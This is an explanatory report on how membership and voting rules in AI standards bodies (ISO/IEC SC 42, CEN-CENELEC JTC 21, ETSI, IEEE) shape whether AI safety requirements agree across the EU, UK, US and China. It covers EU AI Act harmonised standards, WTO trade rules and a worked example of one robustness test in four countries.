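# Membership and voting rules in standards bodies and the global coherence of AI safety requirements

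## How technical standards come to govern AI safety

A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out requirements or methods for repeated use. Standards specify, for example, the dimensions of screw threads and how laboratories test electrical insulation. Since the late 2010s, the bodies that write them have also worked on standards for artificial intelligence, covering how a company should manage an AI system's risks and measure its accuracy, and what an auditor should examine.

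Most of these bodies have countries as members, and each has its own rules on who may join and how votes count. One group of countries votes on the international standards, and a subset of that group votes on the European ones. A company that sells AI in the EU, the UK, the US and China may therefore face one set of safety requirements or several, depending in part on who could vote on each standard. It is less clear how much the voting rules matter, because a standard binds no one until someone outside the standards body gives it force.

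### How a voluntary document gains force

*Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (European Parliament and Council, 2012), the EU's general law on standardisation, defines a standard as a technical specification that a recognised standardisation body has adopted for repeated or continuous application, and "with which compliance is not compulsory". Without adoption by such a body, an AI developer's internal safety policy is not a standard, and neither is a popular benchmark, however many people rely on it. The labels "international", "European" and "national" also depend on which body adopted the standard, not on where people use it. Under the regulation, only three bodies adopt international standards: ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency.

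Following a standard is voluntary unless a legislature names the standard in a statute and makes its content binding. The EU usually writes the goal into law instead, leaves the technical detail to a standard, and attaches a legal advantage to following it, called the presumption of conformity. Once the European Commission has published a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, authorities must presume that a product that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission describes this as shifting the burden of proof to the authority, which has to show that the product falls short. A company may still prove compliance some other way, but it then has to build the proof itself. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) point out in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that without standards, every company would have to invent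 its own proof of adequacy, and assessors would have to judge evidence that is hard to compare across cases.

Certain EU product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product, without an outside body, if it has applied the relevant standards. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI keeps that option only if it has also applied standards cited under the AI Act, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A toy maker that prefers its own methods may have to pay for an outside assessment that a competitor that applied the standards avoids.

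Standards can also gain force without a presumption of conformity, including outside Europe. Public buyers write them into tenders. As the European Parliament and Council summarised them in 2012, the EU's procurement directives told authorities to describe what they wanted by reference to standards where these existed, "or equivalent". Private buyers write standards into contracts. A bank that licenses an AI tool can demand a certificate of conformity with a named standard, and a supplier that lets the certificate lapse then breaches the contract. In a negligence case, a court can treat a published standard as evidence of what a careful developer would have done.

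### The bodies

Each country takes part in ISO, IEC, CEN and CENELEC through one organisation, its national standards body, although Germany divides the work between two. ETSI and IEEE let companies join directly.

| Body | What it is | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|
| ISO | International Organization for Standardization; most subjects | National standards bodies |
| IEC | International Electrotechnical Commission; electrical and electronic technology | National committees |
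| SC 42 | Joint ISO and IEC committee for AI, in full ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | National bodies |
| CEN | European Committee for Standardization; most subjects | National bodies of EU and some neighbouring countries |
| CENELEC | Its electrotechnical counterpart | National committees of the same countries |
| JTC 21 | Joint CEN and CENELEC committee for AI, founded in June 2021 | Experts sent by national bodies |
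| ETSI | European Telecommunications Standards Institute | Companies, authorities and other organisations |
| IEEE | International association of engineers that also writes standards | Individuals and companies |
| BSI | National body of the United Kingdom | UK companies, researchers, public bodies and others |
| ANSI | National body of the United States | US counterparts |
| SAC | National body of China | Chinese counterparts |
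| DIN | National body of Germany (DKE for electrical subjects) | German counterparts |
| AFNOR | National body of France | French counterparts |

SC 42 writes AI standards for the whole world. JTC 21 is to consider adopting international texts, including SC 42's, but its deliverables must also "underpin primarily EU legislation, policies, principles, and values", according to the scope statement in iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*.

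### The European chain, from legal requirement to citation

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software for sorting job applications among the high-risk uses of AI, alongside exam scoring, credit scoring and safety components in robot-assisted surgery. The AI Act requires a company that sells such software to run a risk management system, keep logs, allow for human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. The Act does not specify what level is appropriate for a tool that ranks applicants, or how to measure it; standards are supposed to do that.

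The Commission starts the process with a standardisation request, a legal act that asks one or more of the European bodies to write standards for an EU law. The Commission consults the standards bodies, then sets the content requirements and a deadline with the approval of a committee of member states. The standards bodies then have one month to accept or refuse. A European standard written on request to support this kind of EU law is a harmonised standard, and people in the field call the work on it mandated work. During that work, national bodies in the EU may not publish anything that would prejudice the result, and afterwards they must withdraw national standards that conflict with it.

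The European Commission has made two standardisation requests for AI. It adopted the first, M/593, on 22 May 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal. CEN and CENELEC accepted it, with a deadline of April 2025, and reported significant delays in September 2024. The second request, M/613, is the *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). CEN and CENELEC call M/613 an amendment, but it is legally a new decision that repeals and replaces the old one. It keeps the same ten subjects and rewrites the content requirements to match the final Act. The new deadline of 31 August 2025 seems unrealistic, since it gave the committee only about ten weeks from the decision.

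In M/613, the European Commission also allows JTC 21 to base a harmonised standard wholly or partly on an ISO or IEC text only if that text is compatible with the purpose and approach of the AI Act. The text must be consistent with the Act's definitions, objectives and obligations, and with "Union values and principles". An international standard can therefore be unsuitable even if nearly every country in SC 42 supports it.

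Experts apply through their national bodies to join JTC 21's working groups, which draft the standards. According to slides by the committee's secretariat, circulated as the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), organisations from more than 20 countries take part, and many of the experts had never drafted a standard before. As Bisconti and Galisai explain, drafters use "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation, "may" for a permission and "can" for a possibility. Changing "shall" to "should" turns a duty into advice, so drafters can argue for a long time over one word. Commission officials attend the meetings as counsellors and observers. They do not write the text or vote on it, but they have a good deal of influence because they tell the drafters during the work whether the text satisfies the request.

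Each draft has an Annex Z that matches the draft's clauses to the provisions of the Act. Independent consultants appointed by the European Commission check the match. The Commission also wants Annex Z to list the relevant requirements that the standard leaves out, and to state that the Act's definitions prevail wherever the standard's differ. Bisconti and Galisai call the mapping "a contract with the presumption of conformity", because a vague mapping weakens the presumption and increases the risk of litigation.

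If the mapping is sound, the draft goes to enquiry. Each national body invites comments from anyone in its country with an interest, and the committee works through them. The national bodies then vote formally on the final text, with votes weighted by country. If it passes, CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.

*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that a standard published by CEN and CENELEC creates a presumption of conformity only once it is cited in the Official Journal. The Commission first reviews whether the standard accurately reflects the law and cites it only if satisfied, so even a standard that passed its vote comfortably may never gain legal effect. A member state or the European Parliament can object before or after citation, and the Commission may then refuse the reference, restrict it or withdraw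 it.

Citation also gives the public a stronger claim to access a standard. Standards bodies sell their documents, which are protected by copyright. But on 5 March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice recognised an overriding public interest in the disclosure of harmonised standards, in a case brought by two organisations that wanted free access. M/613 includes a warning to CEN and CENELEC that the public may request the AI standards on that basis.

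### Which duties the standards cover, and from when

The ten subjects in M/593 and M/613 all concern high-risk AI systems: risk management, datasets, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. They correspond to the AI Act's requirements for the systems themselves (Articles 9 to 15), the provider's quality management (Article 17) and conformity assessment (Article 43). The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to cover technical documentation, the subject of Article 11, within these standards rather than in a separate one.

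The AI Act is inconsistent about whether the presumption of conformity covers quality management. For high-risk systems, the paragraph that creates the presumption, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, refers only to the section containing the requirements for the system. Quality management is in the next section, among the provider's obligations. Yet the Commission requested a standard for it, and when Parliament and Council amended the Act in 2026, they referred to a presumption of conformity with both sections. They evidently assume that the presumption covers both, though they left the original paragraph unchanged.

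The same paragraph would also allow a presumption of conformity for general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models, such as large language models, that can do a wide range of tasks. But as of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for these models, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date. Their developers have a voluntary code of practice instead, which does not give that presumption.

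If standards fail to appear, *Article 41* lets the European Commission adopt common specifications, which are its own technical requirements and carry the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. The Commission may do this, for instance, if the standards bodies refuse its request or miss the deadline, provided that no harmonised standard is expected to be cited within a reasonable period. A company that departs from a common specification must justify its own solution as at least equivalent, a heavier burden than for departing from a harmonised standard. CEN and CENELEC have already missed the deadline for high-risk systems, so the Commission may be able to adopt common specifications for them. It cannot yet do so for general-purpose models, because it must first request standards and has not done so.

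The missed deadlines have had a larger consequence. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. On 8 July 2026 Parliament and Council postponed both dates through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Among their reasons they gave the late arrival of standards, along with the slow appointment of national authorities. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now runs as follows:

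- 2 February 2025: the first prohibitions apply.
- 2 August 2025: the obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models apply.
- 2 August 2026: most remaining rules apply, and enforcement begins, including for general-purpose models.
- 2 December 2026: new prohibitions apply to systems that generate sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material.
- 2 December 2027: the rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III apply, recruitment software among them.
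- 2 August 2028: the rules for high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, apply.

Developers of large language models have had legal duties since August 2025, but there is no harmonised standard they can use to meet them. Standards for recruitment software are being developed, though its sellers have no duties under these rules until December 2027.

It is uncertain whether the standards will be ready by then. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the two bodies adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to speed up the work, with a target of the end of 2026. A year later they had published one of the requested standards, EN 18286 on quality management, and the rest were still in development. M/613 itself expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission may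 have to extend or replace it. The Commission will have to make further requests regardless, because the amended Act, in the version published by the Council of the EU (2026), obliges it to ask without undue delay for standards that help companies whose products fall under both the AI Act and an older product law to comply with the two together.

### Managing, testing and assessing

The requested documents differ in what they cover. A management standard covers the organisation. The one on quality management sets out the recruitment-software company's procedures and responsibilities, and how it monitors the product after sale. A company could follow such a standard faithfully and still sell a tool that ranks applicants badly.

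A testing standard concerns the system itself. For accuracy, the European Commission asked for specifications that make providers choose suitable metrics, declare the levels their system reaches and measure them reliably. The Commission defines "accuracy" as the system's capability to perform the task it was designed for. Statistical accuracy, such as the share of correct classifications, is only one possible measure of this capability. The distinction matters for a hiring tool, which can reproduce a firm's past decisions almost perfectly without finding good candidates.

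Conformity assessment means checking that a company or system meets its requirements, and standards for it address whoever does the checking. In M/613, the Commission asked for procedures both for providers assessing themselves and for assessments in which an independent organisation takes part.

Of these, testing is where AI causes the most trouble. A conventional test standard assumes that two competent laboratories will get the same result. Bisconti and Galisai explain that AI undermines this assumption because the same model can give different outputs for the same input, it may have been trained on data that the provider did not collect and cannot fully document, and the provider may update it a month after the test. They propose that standards define reproducibility as stability of the measured properties under controlled variation, rather than as identical output, and that laboratories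 report the variance they find.

That would help with measurement, but it would not settle how well a system has to perform. Bisconti and Galisai argue that an error rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis, so a general AI standard can prescribe methods and records but not meaningful thresholds. They would leave thresholds to further standards for each sector. Two countries could therefore adopt the same general accuracy standard word for word and still accept different error rates in a hiring tool.

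## What it means for two jurisdictions' requirements to agree

Two countries that share an accuracy standard but tolerate different error rates agree in one sense and disagree in another. People use "convergence" for both situations, and also for cases where the rules differ but each country trusts the other's laboratories. For a company with one AI system to sell in two places, there are five separate questions:

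- **Same terms:** do both jurisdictions define "AI system", "robustness" and the like in the same way?
- **Same test method:** would a laboratory do the same things to the system and record the same measurements?
- **Same pass mark:** is a given result good enough in both?
- **Same legal effect:** does passing bring the same advantage, such as a presumption of conformity?
- **Acceptance of results:** will each authority rely on a test report or certificate from the other jurisdiction?

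Some kinds of agreement depend on others. A shared limit of 5 per cent errors means little unless both sides count errors in the same way, which requires shared definitions. Even the definition of "AI system" is not settled. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, and SC 42 define it in similar but not identical words, and the EU adopted the OECD's wording almost unchanged in the AI Act. Jurisdictions can accept each other's test results without having matching rules, because a laboratory in one country can test a product against another country's requirements.

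### How closely a national standard follows an international one

Standards bodies take their formal vocabulary for comparing texts from ISO/IEC Guide 21-1, *Regional or national adoption of International Standards and other International Deliverables* (2005, confirmed in October 2023). The guide defines three degrees of correspondence between an international standard and a national or regional one.

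An *identical* standard has the same technical content and structure as the international one, and the same wording or an exact translation. The national body may make small editorial changes, such as correcting misprints or writing "elevators" for "lifts", and may add purely informative material. Anything acceptable under one text must be acceptable under the other, which ISO and IEC call the "vice versa principle".

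A *modified* standard contains technical differences. The national body must identify and explain them and keep the structure close enough for easy comparison. The vice versa principle no longer holds.

A national standard is *not equivalent* to an international one if its content and structure differ and the national body has not clearly identified the changes, or if it keeps only a minority of the international provisions. ISO and IEC do not count this as adoption.

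Catalogues abbreviate the three as IDT, MOD and NEQ. A "modified" standard can differ from the original in many ways, and a company needs to know in which direction the text has changed. ISO and IEC define the kinds of change below, which are applied here to a standard for testing robustness, meaning how well a system's performance holds up when its inputs vary.

| Change in the national standard | Example | Does meeting the international standard suffice? | Does meeting the national standard suffice abroad? |
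|---|---|---|---|
| Contains less | Drops one test | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Contains more | Adds a test | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Alters a part | Replaces one test with another | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| Offers an alternative | Allows a second method of equal status | Yes | Not necessarily |

A company that builds to the strictest text will meet every country's requirements if countries have only added or dropped tests, but it may not if one of them has replaced a test. A national standard that "contains less" than the international one can also be more restrictive, for example if it permits only one of the three methods that the international standard lets a laboratory choose from.

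Whether a national standard is "modified" or "not equivalent" depends partly on documentation. One that reproduces an international standard in full and adds requirements can be either, depending on whether the national body listed and explained the additions. ISO/IEC want deviations to be visible so that people keep asking whether they are still needed, since a hidden deviation may remain long after the reason for it has gone. They also warn that small changes add up, so two national bodies can each make changes they consider insignificant and end up with standards that are not acceptable in each other's countries.

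Guide 21-1 has no rules for using standards in legislation. The label "identical" therefore shows only that two standards share terms and a test method, and a pass mark if the standard contains one. A European body can take an ISO text, add an informative Annex Z that links its clauses to EU law, and still call the result identical, even though the European version may then carry a presumption of conformity that the ISO version lacks.

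### What WTO law requires of regulators

The main international rules on this are in the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement), which is part of the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* and binds the EU, the UK, the US and China. Article 2.4 covers technical regulations, which are mandatory rules about products. Where a relevant international standard exists or soon will, governments must use it, or its relevant parts, "as a basis for" their regulations. A parallel rule covers the voluntary standards that standards bodies write.

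Governments may depart from an international standard that would be an "ineffective or inappropriate means" of reaching a legitimate objective, such as health, safety or national security. The article gives climate, geography and fundamental technological problems as examples of reasons a standard might be unsuitable. Developing countries have more leeway to deviate. Governments also have an incentive to comply. If a regulation follows the international standard and pursues one of the objectives named in the agreement, the WTO presumes that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade, and a country that objects has to prove otherwise.

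In 2002, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that a regulation cannot have an international standard as "a basis" if the two contradict each other. The EU had reserved the name "sardines" on tinned fish for one European species, whereas an international food standard let sellers use it for others with a qualifier, such as "Pacific sardines". Peru challenged the EU's rule and won, after meeting its burden of showing that the standard would have served the EU's aims. The Appellate Body also rejected the EU's argument that only standards adopted by consensus count, so standards adopted by vote can count too.

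Article 2.4 of the TBT Agreement has limited reach for AI. If the international standard contains no pass mark, a regulator can set its own without contradicting the standard. The agreement also covers goods rather than services. It is clearly relevant to AI in physical products, since the EU notified its draft AI Act to the TBT Committee, where all WTO members sit, in 2021, and the committee later discussed it as a trade concern. But recruitment software sold over the internet may count as a service, and the WTO's agreement on services has a much weaker duty to take account of international standards.

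The TBT Agreement has no list of the bodies whose standards are international. In 2000 the TBT Committee agreed six principles for developing such standards:

- Transparency: outsiders can see what is planned and comment on drafts in time.
- Openness: the relevant bodies of all WTO members can take part without discrimination.
- Impartiality and consensus: the process does not favour a particular supplier, country or region.
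- Effectiveness and relevance: the standard meets the needs of regulators and markets.
- Coherence: standards bodies avoid duplicating each other's work.
- Development dimension: developing countries get help to participate.

McDaniels, Molina and Wijkström (2018), in *How Does the Regular Work of WTO Influence Regional Trade Agreements?*, call this arguably the committee's most important decision in more than twenty years. They examined 260 regional trade agreements to see how far negotiators had taken up the principles, and many of the agreements refer to them.

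The principles leave room for dispute about which bodies qualify. EU law accepts only three bodies' standards as international. Weiss (2016) reads the 2000 decision as making a body's process decisive, rather than its name. Weiss was writing for ASTM International, a US-based standards organisation that is not one of the three and has an obvious interest in that reading, but the text of the principles supports it. ISO and IEC also rely on their process. *Purpose of the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1*, from SC 42's parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1, describes the two organisations' procedural rules as a safeguard for the six principles.

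Openness is the principle that bears most directly on membership rules. In a 2012 dispute between Mexico and the US over dolphin-safe tuna labels, the Appellate Body drew on the principles and found that a body that countries could join only by invitation was not open enough for its standard to count as international. CEN and CENELEC would fail the same test because countries outside Europe and its neighbourhood cannot become full members. The UK and China therefore have no WTO duty to build on a European AI standard, but the EU does have a duty to build on relevant SC 42 standards, subject to the exceptions.

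### Accepting results from abroad

Under a mutual recognition agreement, two governments accept the work of each other's testing and certification bodies. Each government usually keeps its own requirements, so a laboratory in the exporting country tests the product against the importing country's rules, and the importing authority accepts the report without repeating the test. Governments can go further and treat each other's requirements as equivalent, which allows a product that meets the rules at home to be sold abroad even though the rules there are different. The TBT Agreement encourages both arrangements but lets the importing country judge whether the foreign procedure or rule is good enough.

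The trade economist Lucian Cernat estimated in 2023 that a mutual recognition agreement tends to raise the value of exports by 15 to 40 per cent.

An authority needs some reason to trust a laboratory it does not supervise. One is accreditation, in which an independent body checks that the laboratory is competent. Under the mutual recognition arrangement (MRA) of the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC), accreditation bodies evaluate one another and then treat the laboratories each has accredited as equally competent. ILAC's *The World Trade Organization’s Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade recognises the ILAC MRA* cites Article 6 of the TBT Agreement, which mentions accreditation as a way to verify the competence of foreign testing bodies. The arrangement does not, however, oblige a government to accept a laboratory's report. A regulator also trusts a foreign laboratory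 largely because it expects that a local one would have got the same result, and that is somewhat harder to expect with AI.

### One robustness test in four countries

Suppose the maker of a recruitment tool wants to sell it in four countries, A, B, C and D. An accredited laboratory in A takes 200 job applications, adds spelling mistakes, changes the layout, and counts how often the tool changes its decision about whom to shortlist. The tool changes its decision for six applicants, or 3 per cent. The method comes from an international standard that sets no limit on how many decisions may change. The company submits the laboratory's report in all four countries.

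| Country | National standard | Changes allowed | Effect of passing | Report from A | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Identical | 5% | Presumption of conformity | Accepted | Passes |
| B | Identical | 2% | Presumption of conformity | Accepted | Fails |
| C | Identical | 5% | Permission to sell | Rejected; only local laboratories count | Must repeat the test |
| D | Modified: adds a test with hidden text meant to fool the tool | 5% | Evidence of care in court | Accepted | Report is incomplete |

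A, B and C can all truthfully say that they have adopted the international standard without changing a word. In B the limit is in a regulation, so the national standard keeps its IDT label. If B's standards body had written the same limit into the standard, the label would be MOD, but the company would be no better or worse off.

C's technical requirements are the same as A's, so the tool would probably pass there. A mutual recognition agreement between A and C would remove the need for a second test. The same agreement between A and B would achieve nothing, because B already accepts the test report and objects to the result. In D the company may sell the tool without the test, but if a rejected applicant sues, the lack of a test could count against the company.

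Regulators with the same 5 per cent limit, such as those in A, C and D, share a pass mark only if they also agree on the sample size and on how to treat uncertainty. Six changed decisions in 200 applications give an observed rate of 3 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1.4 to 6.4 per cent. A regulator that compares the observed rate with the limit will pass the tool, but one that requires the whole interval to be below the limit will fail it. If the laboratory had tested 2,000 applications and found 60 changes, the interval would be about 2.3 to 3.8 per cent and both regulators would pass the tool.

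China publishes some ISO and IEC texts on AI as national standards, and CEN and CENELEC have written some AI standards of their own. For the same reasons, these facts are not enough to establish whether the requirements agree. A company would still have to ask about pass marks and who may do the testing.

### Whether agreement is worth having

The case for uniform requirements rests on cost and safety. A company that faces four sets of rules may pay for four tests, and may pay again whenever it updates the model. Large developers can absorb this more easily than small ones. If regulators measure the same thing in the same way, the others can immediately interpret a failure that one of them finds, and a regulator with few specialists can build on work done elsewhere. Much writing on AI and trade assumes that fragmentation is a problem. *From Transparency to Standards* (Azevedo, 2025), for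 instance, examines how the TBT Agreement could reduce it.

But countries can agree on a bad requirement. An international text needs support from many of them, and the easiest way to get it is to soften the provisions they disagree on, for example by changing "shall" to "should". A government that then wants a stricter rule may have to defend it at the WTO. It has a reasonable defence if safety is at stake, but the risk of a dispute may still discourage it.

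The other danger is settling on a poor method too early. The robustness test in the example catches a tool that fails on misspellings but misses one that an applicant can manipulate with hidden text. If all four countries wrote that test into law, developers would train their tools to handle misspellings, laboratories would invest in the procedure, and replacing it would require new drafting, new votes and possibly new legislation. Using different methods has some value while nobody knows which is best. If a test misses one unsafe system in five, four countries that all use it will still miss one in five. If some of them use an equally good second test whose misses are unrelated, only one unsafe system in 25 gets past both. Real tests tend to miss some of the same systems, so the gain would be smaller, and it depends on countries sharing their findings.

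These objections apply mainly to shared methods and pass marks. They apply much less to shared terms, or to accepting a competent foreign laboratory's report, because neither commits a country to a level of safety it considers too low. OECD and WTO's *Facilitating trade through regulatory cooperation* (2019) makes a similar point about trade in general, that cooperation can take several forms and can reduce costs while governments keep different objectives. Differences in pass marks are also the easiest to justify, because countries may reasonably disagree about how many applicants a hiring tool may treat inconsistently. A country that finds a shared standard too weak can still adopt it with additional tests, as D did. The company then has more work to do, but it can reuse its existing report.

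## Who may take part: membership by country, company and individual

Country D, which added a hidden-text test to its national standard, could first have tried to get that test into the international one. It would have needed people in the working group that wrote the draft, and support from other countries. The laboratory in A and the maker of the recruitment tool might also have wanted a say. How they would get one depends on whether the standards body's members are countries, organisations or individuals.

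### Countries, organisations and individuals

Companies cannot join ISO or IEC. Under the principle of national delegation, each country takes part and votes as one member. It decides its position in a national mirror committee, where companies, researchers, public bodies and others discuss each draft. BSI's mirror committee for SC 42 prepares the UK's comments and votes, and proposes experts for the international working groups that write the text. These experts act in a personal capacity, while delegates to the full committee represent their country, so an engineer who works for a developer can write a clause that her country later votes against.

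National bodies decide who may join their mirror committees, and companies with foreign parents are not necessarily excluded. ANSI, for example, lets the US branch offices of foreign companies help form the American position.

ETSI grew out of telecommunications, and companies sit in its committees directly. Its members include manufacturers, network operators, ministries, universities and user groups. Organisations established in Europe, broadly defined to include the UK and Türkiye, can become full members, and those from elsewhere can become associate members. Both can send staff to draft standards. The members approve most of ETSI's own specifications. For a formal European standard, however, national standards bodies collect the public comments and cast the final votes. A 2022 amendment to EU law also gives these bodies the sole right to make decisions on work requested by the European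 Commission.

At IEEE, anyone can join a working group that uses the "individual" method, without a nomination from a country or an employer. Participants earn a vote by attending meetings. A wider ballot group, which individuals join through membership or by paying a fee, then votes on the finished draft. In projects that use the "entity" method, each company, university or agency has one vote, however many people it sends. IEEE requires participants to declare their affiliation, because otherwise a company could fill an individual-method group with its own staff without the others noticing.

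| | ISO, IEC, CEN, CENELEC | ETSI | IEEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member | One national body per country | Organisation | Individual or organisation |
| Who drafts | Experts appointed by national bodies, and some from observer organisations | Staff of members | Anyone who joins the group, or representatives of organisations in entity projects |
| Who comments | Interested parties, through their national body | Members; for European standards, also the public through national bodies | Voters, and the public during a review period |
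| Who votes on the final text | National bodies | Members; for European standards, national bodies | Individuals or organisations in the ballot group |

The national route is the slowest for a company, which must persuade competitors and critics at home before its position reaches the international committee. But a multinational can join mirror committees in several countries and make the same case in each.

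### Delegates, experts and observers in JTC 21

CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026) sets out the rights of each participant in a European committee. A country with different national bodies in CEN and CENELEC may send only one common delegation to a joint committee such as JTC 21, so Germany's DIN and DKE have to agree on a position. No more than three delegates from one member should attend a committee meeting at the same time. Delegates must present a national point of view that takes account of all the interests affected. The chair and the secretary must set aside their own national positions, and neither has a vote.

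Working groups write the text, under looser rules. National bodies appoint experts "to serve in a personal capacity". These experts do not have to defend their country's position, but CEN-CENELEC want them to know it so that the committee does not reject the draft later. The three-delegate limit applies to committee meetings, and the working group rules have no similar cap. A country with many willing experts, or a company with staff in many countries, can therefore have far more people writing a standard than it could send to the committee.

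The European Commission, the secretariat of the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) and organisations with a formal liaison can attend committee meetings as observers. Each normally sends one person, who can see the documents but cannot vote. Observer organisations can also appoint experts to working groups, so they may have as much influence as members over a standard's wording, though less over whether it passes.

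National bodies from EU candidate countries can become affiliates if they are not yet members. An affiliate can send two observers to committee meetings and receives all the documents. In return, it must adopt the European standards produced by the committees it takes part in. CEN and CENELEC also sign cooperation agreements with national bodies from more distant countries, which they invite but do not require to adopt European standards.

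### Blue, Red and Yellow members

Every member of CEN or CENELEC must adopt all European standards, withdraw conflicting national ones, belong to ISO or IEC, and follow the WTO's principles for standards bodies. An applicant must show that it has implemented at least 80 per cent of the European standards in force. CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 1* (2024) divides members into three classes by their country's relationship with the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

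| Class | Condition | Countries | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-type | In the EEA | EU countries, Iceland, Norway | Every three years |
| Red-type | In EFTA but outside the EEA, or a candidate for EU membership | Switzerland, Türkiye, Serbia, North Macedonia | Every three years |
| Yellow-type | Another European country that has an agreement with the EU and compatible regulation | UK | Every year |

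The conditions for the Yellow class are the strictest. The country's agreement with the EU should include a way to settle disputes over technical barriers to trade. The country's rules must be convergent or compatible with the essential regulations behind the EU's single market. Its law or the agreement should also contain at least two of the following: a provision for its standards bodies to take part in the European ones, a presumption of conformity for products that follow harmonised standards, and some other sign of equivalent convergence.

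BSI has to keep proving that it meets these conditions. Assessors from other members examine a Yellow-type member for two years running, and in the third year outside assessors check whether the country's regulation is still compatible. The member also pays an extra amount on top of its fee, which CEN and CENELEC calculate from their EU and EFTA grants. Unlike Blue-type and Red-type members, it must report any new national standard that supports national legislation.

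In return, BSI can send delegates, appoint experts, comment and vote. Its vote has less weight on mandated work, because CEN and CENELEC also count the Blue-type members' votes separately. BSI must still adopt the resulting standards, including EN 18286 on quality management, although the AI Act is not law in Great Britain. If the UK passed an AI law that prevented BSI from adopting European standards, the conflict would come up in the yearly assessment. BSI might not lose its membership, since the test concerns single-market regulation as a whole.

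### Participants without an obvious seat

A US AI laboratory with a subsidiary in Dublin, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, can take part in SC 42 through the American mirror committee. Its subsidiary can apply to join the Irish committee, and through it help settle Ireland's position in JTC 21 and put forward an expert for the working groups. CEN-CENELEC require national bodies to open their work to "any party with an interest", subject to each body's own admission procedure, and this principle does not restrict participation by ownership. Ireland still has only one vote, and the laboratory does not gain one of its own. At ETSI, the subsidiary could be a full member and the parent an associate member. At IEEE, the laboratory's engineers could sign up as individuals.

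The German office of a Chinese-owned firm can apply to the German mirror committee and, if admitted, argue there on the same terms as Siemens or SAP. The parent can work through SAC in SC 42, but it has no direct route into JTC 21 because SAC is not a member of CEN and cannot become one. Without a European office, the firm could comment only through someone who had access.

A British expert needs an appointment from a national body, normally BSI, to join a JTC 21 working group. She can then propose text and argue for it on equal terms with a French colleague. If she works for a company in Dublin, the Irish body might appoint her instead, since the working-group rules contain no nationality requirement. Being British affects her influence only if she relies on BSI's vote to defend her text.

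Trade unions can join the mirror committee in their own country, but a European confederation has no national committee to join. EU law therefore singles out four kinds of interest for support: small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers. Small Business Standards (SBS) represents small firms, ANEC represents consumers, ECOS represents environmental groups, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) represents workers. All four follow JTC 21's work, though according to the European Commission ECOS does little more than monitor it. None has a vote, but SBS leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness. ETUC has less formal power than the smallest national body, but it may well have more influence on the text than one that sends nobody to the working groups.

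JTC 21's project list from August 2024, which appeared with ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), includes the editors of several SC 42 texts that JTC 21 uses. Wei Wei of IBM in Germany edited the international standard on AI concepts and terminology, and Milan Patel of Microsoft in the UK edited the one on machine-learning systems. CEN and CENELEC have adopted both as European standards, so European companies use definitions edited by employees of two US companies. The list does not name either person as an editor of JTC 21's own projects.

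An editor keeps the draft and makes the changes the group agrees. The editor has no power to settle a dispute, but whoever proposes the first wording of a compromise has an advantage. Small firms and other organisations also hold these posts. The list names Rania Wazir of leiwand.ai, an Austrian company, as editor of a standard on transparency, and Arnault Ioualalen of the French company Numalis as editor of several on robustness. It gives no employers for the editors of the purely European projects. One of them, Piercosma Bisconti, co-author of *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, edited the trustworthiness framework. Adam Leon Smith appears as editor of five projects, including the one that became EN 18286. The work evidently depends on a few people with the time and experience to do it.

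### Who fills the seats

In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, reported that 55 per cent of 143 JTC 21 members came from companies or consultancies and 9 per cent from civil society. It had to identify members' employers itself because it had no official list of affiliations. The European Commission later explained that the committee's internal platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

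JTC 21's inclusiveness task group got a different result from a questionnaire it launched for the experts in March 2025. According to the European Commission, more than half of the experts are independent or come from civil society, public authorities or academia. CEN and CENELEC keep the results on their internal platform.

The two results may be compatible, because Corporate Europe Observatory counted consultants with companies, while the questionnaire counted "independents" with academics and civil society. A self-employed consultant with corporate clients could be counted in either group. The questionnaire's results also depend on who replied and how they described themselves. The campaign group's method avoids that problem but may misclassify people whose jobs have changed. The campaign group also has an interest in finding a high corporate share, as the task group may have in showing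 progress. Neither figure establishes whether industry has a majority, and people from large AI developers make up a smaller share than people from companies in general.

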